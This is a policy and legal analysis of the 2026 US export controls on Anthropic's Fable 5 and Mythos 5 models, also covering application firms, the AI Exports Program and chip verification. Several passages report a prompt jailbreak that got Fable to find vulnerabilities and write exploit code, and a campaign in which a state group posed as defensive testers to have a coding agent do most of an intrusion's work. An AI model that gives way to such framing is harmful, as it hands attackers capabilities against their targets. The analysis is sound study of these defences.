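A developer can keep a model's weights in the United States and still serve customers worldwide, as when a server in Virginia runs the model to answer a question typed in Toronto. BIS had advised since 2009 that such remote use was generally not an export. In June 2026 the Commerce Department nevertheless required a license for foreign use of two of Anthropic's models. The department lifted the requirement 18 days later without settling whether it had the power to impose it.

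### The letters of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity program.

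On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter requiring an individual license for any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model, including deemed exports. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered every foreign national, including those on Anthropic's staff in the United States. It would last until BIS sent another letter, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*.

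Under these terms a French student in Boston could not use Fable without a license, although an American classmate could. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. Anthropic said Fable had reached hundreds of millions of people. A nationality check that was 99.9 percent accurate would still have misjudged 100,000 of every 100 million people, and letting in even one foreigner by mistake could have counted as an unlicensed export.

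The reported trigger was a finding by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had jailbroken Fable, meaning that they used prompts to bypass its safeguards, and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* cites an administration official as saying that the government first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release. Another official, quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, as saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

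Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that it had received only verbal evidence, and that the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. It later reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the single demonstration of an attack.

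Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the test. The government published no test of its own. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that evaluates advanced models, tested Fable's safeguards from before and after the dispute and found both extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's specialists had a higher opinion of the original safeguards than the department implied in its letter.

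Officials gave the press other reasons. One told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this with it. Each problem has a different remedy: better safeguards for a jailbreak, more time for an unprepared government, and closing the account of an intruder. Because Lutnick put no reason in writing, Anthropic could not be sure which remedy would restore access to its models.

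On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. The letter removed the license requirement on Mythos for organizations named in an annex and for the foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and kept the restrictions on Fable. Mythos became available again first, although it had fewer safeguards, because the government could name everyone who would get it.

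He lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30, and Fable was available again the next day. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company fell short or circumstances changed. These promises function as security conditions, although they appear in neither a license nor a regulation.

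Anthropic separately offered designated officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, with staff and computing power to help test them. President Trump had set up a voluntary process of this kind in a June 2 executive order, which lets developers show models to the government up to 30 days before release. The process became less voluntary in practice after the letters. OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request that same month. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", as S&P Global (2026) reported.

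The November 2026 rule does not clarify the matter. BIS aimed it at remote access to chips and servers, and it sets no terms for using a model that an American developer runs in the United States.

### Is a model an item under the EAR?

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The first, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, 15 CFR § 744.22(b), lets BIS require a license when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a foreign military-intelligence user. Both apply only if there is an item to control and someone is exporting it.

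The EAR cover commodities, software and technology. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks weights fit these categories most clearly because they are the technology itself. But Lutnick named the models, not their weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this a first. The firm points out that "technology", as the statute defines it, means information needed to develop, produce or use another item, and that Lutnick did not identify one. The regulatory definition does include the word "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996, long before today's chatbots existed.

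Commerce can reply with good reason that it need not show a model is technology, because a model consists of weights and the software that runs them, and software is a separate category in the EAR. Section 744.22 also covers any item subject to the EAR, whether or not BIS lists it, so models' lack of a classification number matters little.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that Anthropic could plausibly rely on § 734.7, which excepts widely disseminated software from the EAR.

 

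Fable's many users received only its answers, while the weights and code stayed on Anthropic's servers. Critics can hardly argue both that users never receive the software and that Anthropic has distributed it to them.

### Is an answer a release of technology?

Exporting ordinarily means sending or taking an item out of the United States, but the weights stay where they are when someone in Toronto uses Fable. For the student in Boston, nothing crosses a border, so Commerce has to rely on the deemed export rule. That rule covers only the release of technology or source code, not object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. If Commerce classifies the model as software to get past the first step, it weakens its case here.

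BIS explained in 2016 that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release, because it does not reveal the underlying technology. A Fable user sees no weights, architecture or source code.

Commerce could argue that access lets a rival distill the model and so gradually copy its abilities. Harvard Law Review replies that the deemed export rule excludes object code, even though engineers can, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from it. Distillation also takes a huge number of answers, so it might justify limits on bulk use, but it is a poor reason to stop someone from asking a single question.

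Rozenshtein raises the stronger theory that some of a model's answers are themselves technology. If an engineer in Virginia emailed a foreign client the nonpublic information needed to build a controlled cyberattack tool, that could be an export. There seems to be little reason to exempt the same text because a model wrote it.

| Request from a user in Toronto | What leaves the United States | Is it an export of technology? |
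|---|---|---|
| Translate a lease | A translation | No |
| Explain a flaw that the software's maker has already publicized | Mostly public information | Probably not, since published information mostly falls outside the EAR |
| Write a working attack on an unknown flaw | Nonpublic code and instructions | Arguably yes |
| Answer ten million questions to train a rival model | Text that together conveys some of the model's abilities | Unsettled |

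This theory supports a control on particular answers, but Lutnick's letter covered all answers, as well as leases. To justify that breadth, Commerce would have to argue that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to separate the dangerous answers from the rest. The legal question would then depend on the disputed facts about the jailbreak. The argument also conflicts with the 2016 explanation, because an answer nobody has requested yet is only potential access.

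Supporters of the narrower reading also cite the Remote Access Security Act, since Congress would have little need to give BIS power over remote access if BIS already had it. This supports their reading but does not prove it, because legislators sometimes write bills to confirm a power an agency already claims.

The letter had its strongest legal basis for Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights, since giving them access probably is a release. But Rozenshtein warns that a control on them could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. On June 26, Lutnick exempted the company's foreign staff from the Mythos requirement. He thereby dropped part of the control with the strongest legal basis and kept the legally doubtful control on Fable's public users.

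### Does the military-intelligence rule reach ordinary users?

The general prohibition in BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* applies when an exporter knows an item is meant for military intelligence in countries including Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela. Paragraph (b), which Lutnick used, lets BIS act on an unacceptable risk without showing that the exporter knew about the end use.

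The government's best reply is that a Chinese agent could open an account in Canada under a false name, and that BIS may act against the risk of diversion as well as against direct sales. The 2025 espionage campaign run through Anthropic's coding agent is evidence of this risk. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Anthropic attributed it, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Mayer Brown accepts that the public record gives a factual basis for finding a risk, but says that using it to justify a license requirement for every foreign person is unprecedented.

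The reply would also justify restricting Americans in the United States, which the letter did not do, because an agent who can pose as a Canadian can pose as an American. If Anthropic could not detect false identities, a rule based on nationality would have blocked honest foreigners without stopping agents who posed as Americans.

### What procedure Commerce owed

Section 4817, set out in GovInfo's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, requires the president to establish an interagency process for identifying emerging technologies. Commerce can then impose interim controls on those technologies, including by letter. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick on June 18 whether he had followed the interagency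 and public-notice steps, what evidence pointed to military-intelligence use, and whether the department had judged other models by the same standard.

Kessler told the House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review license applications, he said, but is-informed letters do not necessarily follow the same process. He said the decision was based on "our evaluation of the risks". When asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI.

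Kessler's answer works for § 744.22, which BIS has long used to write to companies without consulting the public. It works less well for § 4817, which calls for a process of identifying a technology before controlling it. Kessler did not claim to have followed that process. Section 744.22 allows a quick private letter but concerns military intelligence in named countries, while § 4817 has no such list of countries. It is not clear that Commerce can cite both to act as quickly as § 744.22 allows with the broader reach of § 4817.

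A court may never decide whether the directive exceeded the Export Control Reform Act. Legion LegalTech, an American company that built its platform on Fable and has employees in Canada, made that claim in a suit filed on June 23, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports. Congress exempted most decisions under the act from the ordinary law on judicial review, so a challenger generally has to show that Commerce went beyond the statute or the Constitution. The government can also argue that the case became moot when Lutnick lifted the controls, though Legion can answer that he kept the power to reimpose them.

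Legion also argues that Fable's answers are "informational materials", which the Berman Amendment protects from controls under the president's emergency economic powers. Lutnick did not invoke those powers, and the Export Control Reform Act has no matching exemption, so the argument would matter more if the government switched to sanctions law. Sanctions law might otherwise suit the government better, because the Treasury Department already uses it to restrict some cloud services to Russia.

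Other critics object to the government's method, whether or not the statute allows it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that is-informed letters are routine but usually concern sales to specific counterparties, and that this one was unprecedented in its breadth. The government can fairly say that publishing a jailbreak would help attackers and that rulemaking takes months, but it could still have published the kind of finding that leads to a letter without describing the technique.

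The complaint that officials singled out Anthropic is harder to judge. The Pentagon had labeled the company a supply chain risk in February, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. The government also pressed OpenAI, which restricted a model at its request, but Anthropic received a letter threatening prosecution.

### Narrower conditions on access

**Approved customers.** The June 26 letter avoided the nationality problem by naming organizations and covering their foreign staff. An employer knows who works for it, but Anthropic could never identify hundreds of millions of strangers. A list of approved customers suits a model like Mythos, which has few users and unusual abilities. However, a small security firm that is not on the list cannot use the model, and companies will find it hard to plan their defenses around a list that the secretary can change at any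 time.

**Blocked countries.** A developer can refuse users whose internet address, telephone number or payment card comes from a particular country. This is easy to do and stops most casual users, but it does little against a state, which can rent a server elsewhere and pay through a front company. Anthropic did not offer Claude in China in 2025, but the espionage group still used it.

**Ownership checks.** A developer could apply the headquarters test in the November chip rule to its business customers. Anthropic announced in September 2025 that it would refuse service to companies more than half owned by firms from countries it does not serve, including China. Checking every customer would be slow, so a developer would probably start with the largest accounts. Checking those would help against distillation but much less against cyberattacks, because the code for a serious attack can fit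 in a few pages, which someone with a small account can request.

**Misuse monitoring.** Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, a policy it says has real downsides with customers. Because monitoring is based on what users do, it can catch an American criminal as well as a foreign spy, but often only late. The espionage group told the model that the work was defensive testing, had it carry out an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, and broke into a small number of its targets before it was caught.

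**Limits on capabilities.** Fable, for example, is the Mythos model with certain abilities blocked. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check requests and answers for dangerous cybersecurity work. Anthropic set them to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past them is still unlikely to reach anything dangerous. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases and sends those requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

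That figure covers only one technique, and an attacker can try repeatedly. Someone with a 1 percent chance on each of 100 independent tries would get through at least once about 63 percent of the time. Anthropic says that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker, but a developer that relies on classifiers also needs to notice repeated attempts. The new classifier also flags more harmless coding work, including requests from people trying to fix code, because defenders and attackers often ask the same questions about it.

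Capability limits and monitoring suit a public model best because neither requires the developer to know anyone's nationality. Restricting access to approved customers suits the version without those limits. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) favors combining these safeguards, arguing that none is perfect and that the aim is to make misuse harder. He also warns that this approach turns companies with strong commercial interests into gatekeepers, which is a reason for the government to test their safeguards independently.

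The government would still need to decide when a model requires stricter terms. Hoefer distinguishes a test based on what a model can do from one based on what it adds to the tools adversaries already have. The first is easier to administer, but nearly every advanced model would eventually fall under the stricter terms. The best argument for it is that nobody can take a capability back once it has spread. This argument is strong for weights but weaker for a hosted model, because the provider can withdraw access, as Anthropic did within hours, although nobody can recall the answers the model has already given.

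For hosted models, the added-risk test is therefore the better starting point. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google that would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score close to zero for added ability. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish technical parameters under 0Y521, a temporary classification for items not yet on the control list. Developers would then know the threshold before releasing a model, and BIS would have to apply it to all of them.

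## Application firms, end uses and bundled exports

An application firm can sell hospitals a tool for sorting medical records without shipping anything. Hospital staff log in through a browser, and the firm sends their requests to a model that another company runs on a third company's chips. The AI chip rules place no direct duties on such a firm, but several older laws do. Which of those laws apply depends largely on whether the customer receives any software.

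### Rules for subscriptions and rules for downloads

Suppose the firm sells its tool in three forms. Under the past BIS position that Wiley Rein describes, the browser version is not an export because the customer receives no code. A phone app that foreign doctors download is an export, however small. If the tool runs on the hospital's own servers, the firm has exported the whole product.

| Rule | Subscription over a network | Delivered software |
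|---|---|---|
| Treasury sanctions | Applies | Applies |
| Entity List | Usually does not apply | Applies |
| Military end-use rule | Usually does not apply | Applies, for China only to listed items |
| Ban on supporting weapons programs and military intelligence | Applies to Americans and American companies | Applies |
| Controls on intrusion and surveillance tools | Usually do not apply | Apply |
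| Encryption rules | Apply only to software the customer downloads | Apply |
| Suppliers' contract terms | Apply | Apply |

Sanctions have the widest reach because they cover services as well as goods. The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control keeps a list of blocked people and organizations. American companies may not do business with them, or with any company in which blocked owners together hold half or more. The office can fine a company even if it did not know whom it was serving. In 2021 SAP, a German maker of business software, agreed to pay more than $8 million over its dealings with Iran. SAP and its partners had sent software, upgrades and patches to users there more than 20,000 times, and cloud companies that SAP had bought had given about 2,360 users there access to their services. The EAR treat sending a patch very differently from letting someone log in to a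 cloud service, but sanctions law prohibited both.

BIS's Entity List restricts items, so a listed company can often subscribe to online software that it would need a license to download. A cautious firm refuses to supply either version, because subscribers often ask for a desktop version later.

The military end-use rule also applies to transfers of items. For China, it covers only items on a special list, but that list includes mass-market software with encryption, which includes much ordinary business software. A firm may sell a route-planning program of this kind to a Chinese grocery chain, but it needs a license to install the program for an army supply depot. If the depot used the program through a browser, the rule would probably not apply. The ban on supporting military intelligence is stricter because it covers any service that an American knows may help a military intelligence user.

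Controls on hacking tools depend on what the seller designed the product to do. Since March 2022 BIS has controlled software specially designed to create, command or deliver programs that break into computers, though an exception lets sellers supply many private customers without a license. The controls would probably cover an agent built to write attacks and launch them against clients' networks for testing, but would not ordinarily cover a general coding assistant that happens to find security flaws. BIS separately controls equipment that intercepts phone calls or analyzes internet traffic on a large scale. All of these controls apply to items rather than services, so a firm that runs the attack agent on its own servers and sends customers only a report may not be exporting anything.

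Application firms encounter encryption rules more often than any other export rules, but worry about them least. Nearly every app encrypts its connections, so its maker has to classify it and in some cases report it to BIS. Most commercial products can then be exported to most countries without a license.

These laws leave a gap for AI products used through a browser, which are the most common kind. A firm that serves all its customers this way must avoid sanctioned customers and must not knowingly help military intelligence or weapons programs, but most of the other requirements do not apply to it. The gap matters little for a medical records tool but more for an AI agent that carries out attacks, because the customer wants the result of the attack and does not need to own the program.

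### Terms that suppliers pass down

Contracts pass some export conditions down the supply chain. A chip exporter that must know a data center's tenants asks the cloud provider, which asks the model developer or application firm that rents from it. Model developers typically require business customers to obey export and sanctions law, stay out of countries the developer does not support, and take responsibility for their own users. The application firm then writes similar terms into its subscriptions. An end customer, such as a clinic in Manila, may be bound by a single sentence in a document that nobody there has read.

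The terms also rest on different tests, so an application firm cannot rely on one check to cover them all. For example, a Singaporean design studio in which five unrelated Chinese companies each own 12 percent fails Anthropic's majority-ownership test, because together they own 60 percent. The studio has no Chinese parent, so its computing use probably does not count toward the limit in the November 2026 chip rule. It also passes sanctions screening unless some of its owners are blocked.

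Enforcing these terms is awkward for the supplier. A model developer may see a single account that serves 40,000 users, and closing it because one of them asks for help with an attack cuts off the other 39,999. OpenAI and Anthropic both let business customers attach a coded user number to each request, so the developer can report a user to the application firm without learning who that user is. The firm can then identify the person and act. A coded user number is more useful than additional legal terms, and developers could reasonably require it of any firm with many users.

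A contract also gives the firm little reason to report problems. If it reports that its largest customer has a hidden owner, it loses the customer and perhaps its own access to the model. Suppliers would learn more if they promised not to cut off firms that report problems promptly.

### Can a rule define an end use by application?

The November 2026 rule on remote use of chips exempts "commercial recommender systems" from its license requirement for data centers that supply Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives the systems used by online retailers and social media companies as examples. It says it exempted them because "these functions do not pose the same national security threat."

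The exception is sensible because it spares BIS from reviewing license applications for work that it does not want to stop. Chinese online shops and video apps need a lot of computing power to rank products and videos for customers abroad, and this ranking does not help anyone design missiles.

The reason is weaker for social media than for shopping. BIS lists "weaponized disinformation" among the dangers of advanced AI, and a social network's recommender determines which posts people see. In 2024, Congress ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, partly because lawmakers feared that the Chinese government could manipulate its recommender. BIS can answer that limiting chips is a poor way to prevent this, because a company can bias its rankings without using more computing power.

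It may be difficult to tell whether chips are being used for recommendations or for other work. Suppose a Spanish cloud provider rents 1,500 H100s to the Spanish subsidiary of an online retailer in Hangzhou. The chips rank products for shoppers from morning until late evening. For eight hours each night, when few people shop, the retailer uses all of them to train a language model.

The 1,500 H100s have a combined TPP of about 23.7 million. TPP measures how fast chips can work, regardless of how long they are used, so the retailer would be wrong to argue that training for only a third of the day lowers the figure to 7.9 million and makes a license unnecessary. The better reading is that BIS exempted an activity and not the chips, so the provider needs a license once the night training begins.

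The retailer could also do enough computing at night to train a capable model. Running 1,500 chips for eight hours a night provides 12,000 chip-hours, so the retailer could match the 2.8 million chip-hours used to train DeepSeek V3 in about 233 nights.

The provider may never find out that a customer has changed how it uses the chips. It can see how busy the chips are, how much power they draw and how much data moves between them. Ranking products for live shoppers produces traffic that rises at lunchtime and falls after midnight, while training a large model keeps many chips working together for weeks. But companies also train their recommenders, and that can look much like training a language model. Some recommenders now contain language models that read product descriptions. If a retailer trains a language model for that purpose and later turns it into a chatbot, the provider could not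 detect the change.

A fixed division of the chips would make the exception easier to apply. The provider could reserve 750 H100s, just under the threshold, for any purpose and put the other 750 in a separate pool with its own accounts and logs. The retailer would promise to use the second pool only for recommendations. It could still lie, but it would have to keep lying in records that an inspector could compare with its sales traffic. However, half of the chips would be partly idle every night.

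ByteDance runs TikTok's recommender and also develops Doubao, a family of language models. The B200 chips it uses in Norway are well over the threshold, and whether that site needs a license could depend on which of the two businesses uses them.

Defining a rule's scope by application works better when the rule binds the firm that makes the application. In 2024 the Treasury barred American companies from providing cloud services for enterprise management software, and for design and manufacturing software, to anyone in Russia. A company that sells accounting software knows what its product does, but the recommender exception requires a data center owner to know what someone else's program does.

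### The American AI Exports Program

While BIS was adding conditions to some exports, another part of the Commerce Department was organizing companies to export more. President Trump's Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), directed Commerce to support "full-stack" packages, in which a group of companies offers a foreign buyer everything from chips to applications. The order lets the government back selected packages with loans, loan guarantees, equity investments and political risk insurance.

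Commerce was supposed to establish the program within 90 days of July 23, 2025, but it did not open the call for packages until April 1, 2026. Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) described the rollout as delayed and "sometimes marred by confusion."

The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) contains the rules for applicants. A consortium can have any number of members and any legal structure, but its anchor member must be an American company without a foreign parent. The call sets different terms for each layer.

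| Layer | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| Chips, servers, cloud and networking | At least 51 percent US content by value, with disclosure of anything from companies based in or controlled from a country of concern |
| Data pipelines and labeling | No member based in or controlled from a country of concern |
| Models | Owner at least 51 percent American and free of ownership or control from a country of concern |
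| Security | The same limit on members as for data, plus a description of the privacy and security measures |
| Applications | The same limit on members as for data |

The term "country of concern" comes from the 2026 defense authorization act, and CyberScoop's *Commerce setting up new AI export regime* gives China and Russia as examples. An American company can meet the ownership requirement for an open-weight model by deploying, securing and supporting it, even if a foreign company developed it. A package could therefore include a French open-weight model if an American firm fills that role, but not Kimi K3, because its developer, Moonshot, is Chinese.

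Commerce can waive some of the American content and ownership terms for a foreign "National Champion Enterprise", but only in a package for that company's own country. A Korean chip maker could supply most of the hardware in a package for Korea but could not use the waiver in a package for Vietnam. This seems a sensible concession to governments that want American technology without shutting out their own industry.

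The security terms are less detailed. *Promoting the Stack*, a paper from the think tank IAPS, quotes the administration's AI Action Plan as referring to "deals that meet U.S.-approved security requirements and standards". Under the call, applicants instead describe their security measures and the standards those measures would follow. The call mentions the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) Cybersecurity Framework and a NIST catalog of security controls, "or comparable frameworks appropriate to the target markets". The catalog has separate baselines for low-, moderate- and high-risk systems, and the call does not specify which one applies. BIS's abandoned 2025 standard for data centers was more specific, requiring FedRAMP High.

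Commerce prohibits subcontractors and local partners that come from a country of concern, but it does not require applicants to name those outside the consortium unless their names are needed to calculate American content. This leaves a gap in the limits on foreign participation, because local partners install and maintain the systems and are among the people best placed to copy data or tamper with a server.

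### What faster license review is worth

A designated package may get "prioritized review processes for linked license applications". The International Trade Administration sets no deadline for that review and says that designation does not guarantee approval. BIS's standards for approving a license stay the same, so the only benefit is that applications may be reviewed sooner.

The value of quicker licensing depends on what the package contains and where it is going. A seller could lose a sale to a Malaysian company's data center if the license for the chips is delayed by several months. The same chips need no license when they go to a hospital group in Britain, and neither does a medical records tool that doctors use through a browser. An application firm would therefore gain more from introductions and financing than from quicker licensing.

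Applicants do not have to name a buyer. They list the products, destinations and uses that might raise export-control questions, and describe how they comply with the rules. Officials can then study a consortium's screening methods once rather than for every sale. But most of the risk comes from the buyer, the site and the people who will run it, which officials can judge only when the license application arrives. The time saved should therefore come from the review of screening methods.

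Commerce received 78 applications by the deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Under its own timetable, it would have decided on the last complete applications by about mid-September. It named the first 33 consortia on November 16, as Stan (2026) reported in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, and by then had renamed the program the American SI Exports Program. Salesforce, which makes customer management software, offers a package that runs AI agents on its own and other companies' models.

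A package can be on the list without having any buyers. Under the call, Commerce will designate every proposal it finds to be in the national interest, with no cap and no fixed scoring, so a place on the list is little evidence of how secure a package is. *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) warned in June that the program could become a way to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. Salesforce, for example, says that governments in more than 30 countries already use its technology, so a new foreign contract would not by itself prove that the program had helped.

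A further round, for "on-demand" groups, opened for applications on November 30 and may suit application firms better. *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) explains that each group forms around one foreign opportunity and supplies only the layers that opportunity requires. Since the buyer and site are known from the start, the U.S. Department of Commerce could attach specific security conditions to each deal.

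### Who answers for a breach?

The call makes the anchor member the "single point of contact" for communications, but does not make it liable for the other members. Every transaction must comply with export law and license conditions, but the call does not specify which member must ensure this.

Suppose an American application firm leads a package for a hospital group in Thailand. An American cloud company runs the data center in Bangkok on Nvidia chips, and a model developer supplies the model. The hospitals need less computing power than the partners expected, so the cloud company rents 900 spare H100s to a subsidiary of a Chinese company. Those chips have a combined TPP of about 14.2 million, so the cloud company needs a license and is the obvious party to punish if it doesn't get one. Nvidia would be at fault only if it knew of the plan when it sold the chips. The application firm signed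 the proposal but can't see how the spare chips are used.

Suppose the cloud company behaves well, but one clinic on the system never uploads a patient record, and its staff use the medical tool to translate intercepted military messages. The application firm is the most likely to notice, because it knows what normal use looks like. If it learns that the clinic is a front for Chinese military intelligence, it has to stop serving the clinic, whether or not it holds any license.

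If a firm has only a suspicion, warning its partners gives them a red flag too, and they must then investigate or risk a penalty. Their lawyers may prefer not to receive such warnings, and the firm may not want to upset companies it depends on. The firms therefore have a reason not to share information, even though they could detect far more by pooling it.

When Commerce designates a package, it could ask applicants to state who checks each kind of customer, who can cut one off and who must be told about a suspicion. Applicants already explain who will build, own, operate and support the system. Each company would be responsible for what it controls, and the consortium's anchor would also be responsible for passing warnings on. BIS could treat a prompt warning as a strong reason for leniency and remove a package from the list if the anchor withheld one. Making the anchor liable for everything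 would be simpler, but only the largest companies could then afford to lead a consortium.

### What the June 2026 withdrawal did to firms downstream

When Anthropic switched off Fable and Mythos on June 12, every product that used them lost access. Even an application firm in Ohio with only American customers lost Fable, although the Commerce Department's order concerned foreigners. Such a firm might have been able to confirm its customers' nationality, at least when they were employers with personnel records, but it had no license to apply for and no say in how Anthropic complied.

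The damage was limited because Fable had been on sale for only three days. Most firms could probably go back to the model they had used the week before, and the order did not cover Anthropic's older models. Firms that had planned a product around Fable, such as Legion LegalTech, were worse off.

Switching models takes an application firm extra work. The firm has written and tested its instructions for one model, and a replacement may misinterpret a contract clause that the first model handled well. A hospital or bank may also have to approve the new version before its staff can use it. Firms that waited for Fable instead of switching got it back with a stricter classifier from Anthropic, which could block legitimate requests from a coding assistant's customers and lead them to complain.

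A firm can protect itself by keeping a second model tested and ready, preferably from another developer, and by promising its customers a level of service rather than a named model. This costs money every month to guard against an event that may never happen again. Running an open-weight model on its own servers is safer still, because nobody can switch it off remotely, but the best closed models may perform better.

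Foreign buyers have more reason to worry. Commerce was accepting proposals for export packages throughout the shutdown, and the deadline fell on June 30, the day Secretary Lutnick lifted the last restrictions. Lutnick, who chooses which packages to recommend abroad, had just made the model layer of some of them unusable. A health ministry comparing an American package with a Chinese open model would be right to ask what would happen to its hospitals if he did it again. The call for proposals includes no assurances for buyers about this. Unless the model itself posed an immediate danger, Commerce could give approved buyers a grace period before a model restriction took effect, like the 90 days BIS gave data centers in November.

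## Which conditions can be verified and enforced

A security condition is enforceable if the government can detect a breach, reach whoever is responsible and impose a penalty that outweighs the gain from cheating. A condition that fails any of these tests will mostly bind honest companies. For example, BIS might learn that a Malaysian reseller has sent its chips on to Shenzhen but have nobody to punish because the reseller was a shell company that has since closed.

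Whether a penalty is large enough depends on how likely the violator is to pay it. The maximum civil penalty for an export violation is about $374,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Suppose a reseller can make $3 million by diverting servers worth $10 million. The fine could reach $20 million, so the reseller should expect to lose money only if the chance of paying it is above 15 percent. A willful violation is also a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Prison is a serious threat to an executive in California but a weaker one to a broker in a country that does not extradite to the United States.

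Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, compare ten ways to detect a breach and think all ten could be running within about a year. Some check where chips are, and others check who uses them or for what purpose. Using their own judgment rather than tests, they rated how reliably each method would catch state-backed buyers, companies that hide behind shell firms, and brokers who supply unauthorized customers.

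### Inspections, cameras and recalls

| Method | How it works | What it needs | How soon | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document check | An auditor follows a sample of chips through licenses, invoices, shipping papers and warehouse records | Records from every company in the chain | BIS already has the authority | Forged papers, and foreign resellers who keep their books closed |
| Site inspection | Inspectors compare serial numbers in the building with the inventory | Entry to the site and a current inventory | In use now | High cost, and dummy machines |
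| Fixed cameras | Inspectors watch the server room over an encrypted link | Tamper-resistant cameras, each in view of another | About a year | A synthetic video feed |
| Guided video tour | An inspector tells staff which racks to open on live video | Staff with a suitable camera | About a year | A staged room or altered video |
| Random recall | BIS names chips by serial number, and the owner must ship them to a US embassy or similar office within 24 to 48 hours | A registry of chips, and secure storage at the embassy | About a year | Swapped serial numbers or replica chips |

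Avellar and Grunewald rate site inspections highly, but a 2026 criminal case shows how a smuggler might defeat one. Prosecutors allege that three men linked to Super Micro, an American server maker, staged non-working replica servers to hide that the real ones had gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm during the inspection. The replicas carried manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, so an inspector who only read the labels would have found every server present. Inspectors should check that the machines run, and preferably also verify the identity of a sample of chips using their built-in cryptographic keys.

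Inspectors can test a sample of chips instead of every one. If 500 of a site's 10,000 chips are missing, a random sample of 60 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one missing chip. The inspector has to choose the sample, and the owner must have little time to prepare.

Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips in which operators replaced about 0.45 percent a year, which would be 45 a year at a site with 10,000. Recalling 60 chips would therefore more than double the number that technicians at such a site have to remove that year. A large site could still manage this, particularly if BIS lends it spare chips. But the 48-hour limit seems too long, because a courier can fly from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur in an afternoon.

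All of these methods apply only to declared sites. Before 1991, international nuclear inspectors in Iraq concentrated on declared facilities and missed a secret weapons program. Similarly, a data center in Johor can pass every inspection while its owner runs diverted chips in a building that BIS does not know about. To find that building, BIS needs shipping records, informants or chips that report their location.

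### Timing a chip's reply

Advanced AI chips contain unique cryptographic keys, so a chip can prove its identity over a network. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, so the reply time sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the landmark.

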